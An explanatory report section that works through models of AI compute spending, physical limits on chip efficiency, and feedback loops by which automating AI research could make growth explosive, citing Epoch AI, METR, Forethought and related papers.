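In Epoch AI's ownership model, owning and running a data centre costs about 19% of its purchase price each year. At that rate, UBS's $3.9 trillion of spending would need to generate about $750 billion a year in revenue or internal savings to break even. That figure rises to about $1.2 trillion if servers last only three years and falls to about $620 billion if they last seven.

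Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Together that is about a tenth of the $750 billion AI would have to bring in, although both companies are growing quickly, and advertising and other businesses also use the new machines. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, according to the 2024 study, so the required revenue is a little over 1% of their pay. Nobody can yet measure how much of their work AI will do, so any claim that AI will earn this much is a judgement.

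AI capex of $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output. The next table shows how many times annual spending could double before reaching a given share of world output, assuming that output is $110 trillion. The large cloud companies' capex has recently grown about 70% a year, and UBS expects 40% growth in total AI capex in 2027.

| Ceiling, share of world output | Annual spending | Doublings left | Years at 70% growth | Years at 40% growth |
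|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3% | $3.3 trillion | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | $11 trillion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

Economic growth would raise these ceilings, but at 5% a year it adds only about a third of a doubling in four and a half years. A ceiling of 10% of world output is generous, because AI would then take two-fifths of all the world's investment, which is roughly a quarter of output and includes houses, roads and factories.

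AI developers can temporarily grow their compute faster than the world's total by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, capital spending must then grow 2.7-fold a year for compute to grow fourfold. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about 18% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

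Hardware would keep improving even if spending slowed. If capex stayed flat, each year's money would still buy more compute than the last, and most older chips would remain in use. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth could feasibly continue to 2030 on every trend it examines, and lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

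### Physical limits

Physical limits are much higher. Today's chips represent bits by holding or releasing electric charge, and each switch of a transistor uses energy roughly proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Engineers can reduce both, but the wires between transistors also store charge, and at very low voltages transistors leak current and make errors. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that chips could improve about 100-fold within this technology. Nobody has built such a chip, so the estimate is an engineering judgement.

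Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, applies to any computer that erases information. Erasing one bit releases at least

energy = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10^-13 joules each, which is 240 million times the limit for one bit.

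But a multiplication erases many bits. If each operation has to erase 240, the best possible chip would be a million times as efficient as an H100, which matches Davidson and colleagues' estimate of about six orders of magnitude in all. If each has to erase 2,400, the best possible chip would be only 100,000 times as efficient. The limit is well-established physics and the H100's power use has been measured, but the number of erased bits is an assumption. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle be more efficient still.

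The energy efficiency of GPUs improved 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a further hundredfold improvement would take about 19 years, and a millionfold improvement would take 56. A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit price-performance too, because electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's ownership model. If chips stopped becoming more efficient and electricity prices didn't fall, a dollar would buy only about 14 times as much compute even if everything else were free.

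Companies could also build more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, though they call their numbers very rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of all AI chips sold at over 10 GW. Servers and cooling may bring the total to around 20 GW. Five orders of magnitude more would be 2,000 terawatts, which is about 100 times as much as people now use for all purposes and a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The limit therefore depends largely on how much of the planet people would be willing to cover with solar panels.

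Davidson and colleagues add another nine orders of magnitude for capturing all the sun's energy in space. This is close to the ratio of the sun's total output to the energy that reaches the Earth, about two billion to one.

Both production figures leave out the cost of the chips. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. At the same prices, buying 100,000 times as many would cost about $20,000 trillion a year, roughly 180 times the world's current economic output.

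## Growth models: what the estimates imply for the pace of AI

Growth models use estimates of how fast compute can grow to estimate how fast AI can improve. The simplest models assume that AI does none of the research that improves software and chips. In these models, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute.

### Progress without feedback

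The Epoch Capabilities Index combines an AI model's scores on many tests into a single number. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). By that estimate, doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

| Growth in compute per year | What it corresponds to | Points per year from compute |
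|---|---|---|
| × 4 | Past trend for the largest training runs | 9.0 |
| × 2.5 | Recent growth in AI chip sales | 6.0 |
| × 1.49 | Flat spending on chips that improve 49% a year | 2.6 |

Better algorithms add another 7 points a year if they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds annually. With compute growing fourfold a year, the total is about 16 points, close to the 15 a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since April 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the total would fall to about 10.

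Algorithms might not keep improving as before, because researchers need compute to test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. They measure capability by the time horizon that the research organisation METR uses, which is the length of software task, in working time for a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. In their model, long-run growth in the time horizon is

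gY = γ × (gC + r × gE),

where gC is the growth rate of training compute, gE the growth rate of compute for experiments, r the returns to algorithmic research, and γ the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. If the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves growth in the time horizon.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms stay almost the same while compute varies. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single value of γ fitted the data well over four orders of magnitude. However, they had to infer most of the time horizons from other tests, and the trend flattened slightly at the high end.

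The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. It reaches 80% seven years later than the old trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 comes one year late, and one due in 2033 comes five years late. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and AI that can do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

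Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute grows half as fast and hiring doesn't change, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. METR also expects AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

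Recent data fit the proportional rule less well. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months. Even doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year. OpenAI's data-centre power grew about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, which implies roughly fourfold growth in compute once more efficient chips are included. Something besides the amount of compute must have contributed, such as new ways of training models to reason. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late, though a slowdown in compute would still cause delays.

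### What a larger budget buys

Slower growth in compute affects all developers, but a rich developer can still outspend the rest. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the resulting lead eventually shrinks, however fast the leader's budget grows. They measure performance by loss, the average error a language model makes when predicting the next token. Loss falls with compute C according to

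loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so everyone's effective compute per dollar grows almost fourfold. The leader also increases spending 3.57-fold a year, while a "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000.

The table follows from their equation. Its last column shows the lead on Epoch AI's index, assuming that the index continues to rise 6.5 points for each factor of e.

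| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Gap on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 8 points |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 28 points |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 83 points |

The gap in loss peaks after about 3.3 years because both developers are approaching the same floor, and the leader gets there first and has little left to gain. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the peak comes after about nine years, but the pattern is the same.

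The lead on Epoch AI's index keeps growing throughout. Nobody has tested the index over so wide a range, but the contrast shows that the argument depends on which measure is used. Suppose a weaker model makes a mistake in 1% of the steps in a task and a stronger one in 0.5%. The weaker model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error and the stronger one 138, so a difference of half a percentage point in the error rate can double the time horizon.

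Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. When they model tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They also say their argument applies to models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from their own attempts at a task. Such training has no obvious equivalent of the floor that human text sets.

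People who only run models should catch up sooner than those who train them. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, the same budget pays for a model ten times as large, which took about 100 times as much compute to train. The data on running models support convergence, since models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The evidence on training budgets is inconclusive because Gundlach and colleagues had to use the size of open models as a rough substitute for spending.

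The model also assumes that the meek developer gets the same algorithms as the leader. A leader that used its extra compute to run AI researchers, and kept their discoveries secret, would improve its algorithms faster than everyone else. Models with feedback allow for that possibility.

### When growth becomes explosive

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI works on software, chips, technology in general and ordinary production. Better technology in one area helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research.

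A simplified version shows how the loops combine. Let S be the efficiency of software, H the quality of chips and K the amount of chip hardware in use. Effective compute is then

C = S × H × K.

Let g stand for a growth rate and f for the share of a sector's tasks that AI does. If the human workforce stays constant, long-run growth is

gS = 1 × fS × gC

gH = 5 × fH × gC

gA = 0.53 × fA × gC

gK = fY × gC + gA.

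In the equation for software, research effort grows at fS times the growth rate of effective compute, because AI does a share fS of the work, and each doubling of research doubles software efficiency once. The equation for chips has the same form, but each doubling of research doubles chip quality five times, in line with the historical estimate of r for hardware. A stands for general technology, where ideas have been much harder to find. Investors put a constant share of output into chips, so the stock of chips, K, grows as fast as the economy. The economy grows because AI does a share fY of ordinary production and because general technology improves.

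Growth factors multiply, so gC is the sum of gS, gH and gK. Substituting the equations above gives

gC = (fY + fS + 5fH + 0.53fA) × gC.

If the sum in brackets is below one, each round of improvement causes a smaller one, and growth fades unless people keep adding workers or money. If it is above one, each round causes a larger one and growth accelerates. The sum plays the same role as the number of new neutrons in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. Growth therefore becomes explosive when

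fY + fS + 5fH + 0.53fA > 1.

If AI works only on chips, the condition becomes 5fH > 1, so AI needs to do more than 20% of the tasks in chip research. If AI does the same share f of the tasks in both chip and software research, the condition becomes 6f > 1, and the threshold falls to about 17%.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that r for hardware is 5. The table shows the same calculation with r at 2, which is close to the lower historical estimates, and at 1.

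| Where AI does the work | Threshold if r = 5 | If r = 2 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Chips and software, equal shares | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| All four sectors, equal shares | 13% | 22% | 28% |

If r is 1, fully automating chip research brings the sum to exactly one. Growth would then be steady and exponential, and explosive growth would require AI to do at least some work outside chip research.

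If thinking makes up 60% of chip research, as Forethought assumes, AI has to do a third of the thinking to reach even a 20% threshold for the research as a whole.

### The six-year simulation

The growth paper also includes a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in each of the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite growth, within six years. Physical limits would prevent infinite growth, so the result describes very rapid growth up to those limits.

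With these shares the sum is

0.05 + 1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 = 1.33.

Software alone contributes 1, exactly the threshold for explosive growth, so almost any AI work elsewhere makes growth explosive. The result depends on the returns to software research as much as on chips. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought list estimates of these returns: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of planning and scheduling), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. A related study's adjusted estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

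A model with a single technology gives a rough idea of how much such differences matter. If AI does all the research and R is the strength of the feedback, the time until growth becomes infinite is

time = 1 ÷ [(1 − 1/R) × g],

where g is the initial growth rate. The next table keeps the simulation's shares of AI work and starts with technology tripling each year.

| r for software | r for hardware | Strength of feedback | Years to infinite growth |
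|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.33 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1.03 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.83 | never |

The one-technology model doesn't reproduce the six-year result, because the full simulation has several sectors that start at different speeds. But the simpler model does show how sensitive any such date is to the assumed returns. Lowering the returns to software from 1 to 0.7 delays the explosion by about three decades, and lowering the returns to hardware as well prevents it.

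The equation for K also needs a correction for the short run, because it assumes that when the economy grows 10%, the stock of chips grows 10% too. At an elasticity of supply of 0.5, chip purchases grow only a third as fast as spending, so the parts of the sum that depend on higher output shrink to a third. In the simulation, that lowers the total only from 1.33 to 1.28, because little of it comes from output. Limited chip supply has more effect on the gains from improvements in chip quality, because a better design does nothing for AI research until factories have made it in large numbers.

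### How long each loop takes

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops by how long each takes to turn a better idea into more computing power: software, chip technology (the research that makes chips better) and chip production (building and running more factories).

| Loop | Main cause of delay | Length of delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
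| Software | Training a new model | about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making enough new chips | many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building fabs | years | 80% |

They expect AI to automate software research first, since it is entirely virtual and AI companies have the data to train on. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that engineers pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots. The loops would therefore start in order from least to most likely to accelerate.

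The high figure for production assumes that robots can build everything a fab needs, including more robots. Twice as many robots could then build twice as much, and output would more than double if they also improved their own design. Scarce materials could reduce the gain, although innovation has historically made up for such shortages.

The delay for chip technology depends on what changes. A fab can start making a new design within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist takes about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's AI revenue has doubled. Nvidia's Blackwell design took about a year from its announcement to account for roughly half of spending on AI chips. A better lithography machine, which prints the circuits, takes longer because its maker has to build it and chip companies have to install it.

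Delays also matter because the equations for explosive growth assume that better chips immediately help to design their successors. If researchers always have to work with chips designed at least a year earlier, the research done in any year has a fixed upper limit, and growth can't become infinite at a finite date, though it can still get faster every year. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI would shorten the delays, for instance by finding faster ways to build fabs, and that the quickest improvements would come first and pay for the slower ones.

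They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. Adding a loop raises the chance because the returns add up. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would be 82.5% for the first two and 96.5% for all three. The estimates are lower because the loops share a risk. If greater intelligence does little to speed up research, for example, all three loops are weak.

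These percentages are judgements that they call very rough, and don't account for regulation or conflict. They also put little weight on their central estimate for chips. They estimate r for that loop at around 4, far above the threshold, but their 65% leaves about a one-in-three chance that r is below it.

The probabilities allow for very different futures. In a gradual scenario, software and chip research can't sustain acceleration, and growth speeds up only as robots build more factories. In a bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and further progress depends on new chips and fabs. In the fastest scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months and helps shorten hardware delays. The cost of making compute would largely determine the pace of progress in the gradual scenario, and in the bumpy scenario after the burst.

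### Tasks that AI cannot do

The threshold of 20% assumes that AI's work on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. Research may instead resemble an assembly line, where one slow station holds up the rest. In the extreme case, every task is essential and nothing can replace it. If AI does a share f of the tasks very quickly, people can concentrate on what remains, and research speeds up by a factor of

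1 ÷ (1 − f).

The table compares this with the assumption behind the thresholds, which is that effort equals (AI work)^f × (human work)^(1 − f). AI work rises a thousandfold in the middle column and without limit in the last.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Speed-up if tasks partly replace each other | Speed-up if every task is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 4 | × 1.25 |
| 50% | × 32 | × 2 |
| 90% | × 500 | × 10 |
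| 99% | × 930 | × 100 |

If every task is essential, AI that does 20% of chip research gives it a one-time speedup of a quarter and does not cause an explosion. If one task in ten always needs a person, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

Davidson and colleagues find in their growth model that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This is because, as the last column shows, research doubles in speed each time AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks. Progress can therefore keep accelerating if the human share keeps falling quickly.

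The reply is mathematically correct, but much of the argument depends on automation being "fast enough". To double research speed every year, AI would have to take over half of the remaining tasks every year, and the tasks left until last are probably the hardest to automate. In chipmaking, these include installing machines, tracing faults in a new process and building fabs. Robots might speed up fab construction, which takes years, but researchers would still have to wait for test wafers.

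### Whether thinking can replace compute

Software research has its own version of the physical experiment, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace compute. Their equation for software progress is

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

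where A is the quality of algorithms, K the compute available for research and L the amount of thinking by people and AI. F combines compute and thinking into research effort, and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ shows whether better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ again allows for duplicated work.

Whether software can improve explosively without new chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above one, thinking can replace compute, and an explosion is possible if φ + λ is above one. If σ is below one, compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above one. That would mean a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

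One estimate uses 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can easily substitute for researchers' work. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, so the two appeared to replace each other well.

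Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading AI models of the day. They replaced total research compute with the number of such experiments a firm could afford. Leading models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

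The two 95% ranges do not overlap, even after allowing for errors in the underlying data. The first runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, and the second ends at about 0.7. Whether the estimates imply that software can improve explosively by itself therefore depends on the method, and the data can't show which method is right.

The data are weakest on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training, in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would have little effect, because the method uses changes over time. But assuming a constant ratio also holds constant the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs the second estimate is meant to compare, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final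 training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that the assumed ratio was far too low, at least on a broad definition of experiments. Whitfill and Wu also worked on that later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

Even if σ is below one, the ceiling could be low or very high. The following figures assume that compute and thinking initially matter equally and that research compute stays fixed.

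| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.3 |
| 0.5 | × 2 |
| 0.7 | × 5 |
| 0.9 | × 510 |

An elasticity of 0.9 would rule out an endless software explosion but still allow research to become hundreds of times faster.

AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment. If they can predict how a large model will behave from a test one-thousandth its size, the same compute can run 1,000 times as many experiments. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusions, but if AI kept getting better at such predictions, the shortage of experiments would keep easing.

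There is a further reason why software progress might need more compute. Many recent algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once algorithms are good enough for the available compute, better ones add nothing until T grows. They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year, and might look for a different kind if compute stopped growing.

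### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI's help with research is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. Their condition multiplies three effects:

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The returns to research are estimated at 1, because algorithms improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold. Each improvement in algorithms by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to capability on Epoch AI's index. The effect of capability on research therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research roughly 15% more productive.

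They estimate the actual effect from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who said Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies showed no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three effects 0.56, so the condition fails. To meet it over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

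Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A twofold gain works out to 4% per point. Labour is also only part of the cost of AI research. If labour is a third of that cost, a fourfold gain for engineers raises total research effort 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they cite two figures that AI companies reported about their own products. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions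 than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

Gains may also be limited to work that AI can easily check. Suppose a training run spends half of its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if the first process came to need no compute, the run would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency would only double. Progress could speed up sharply for a while and then slow. AI might also get much better at optimising code and mathematics without improving as much at less well-defined work, so that AI research accelerated before the wider economy did.

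A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. In the long run, feedback of strength R multiplies the progress that comes from outside inputs by 1 ÷ (1 − R). If R is 0.56, the same growth in researchers and compute produces 2.3 times as much progress as it would without AI's help. If R is 0.28, it produces 1.4 times as much. Companies would then have more reason to buy compute, because each purchase would also bring more research.

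The threshold itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering all parts of AI development, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their 9% estimate. But research effort now seems to be growing faster than before. If it grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 11%.
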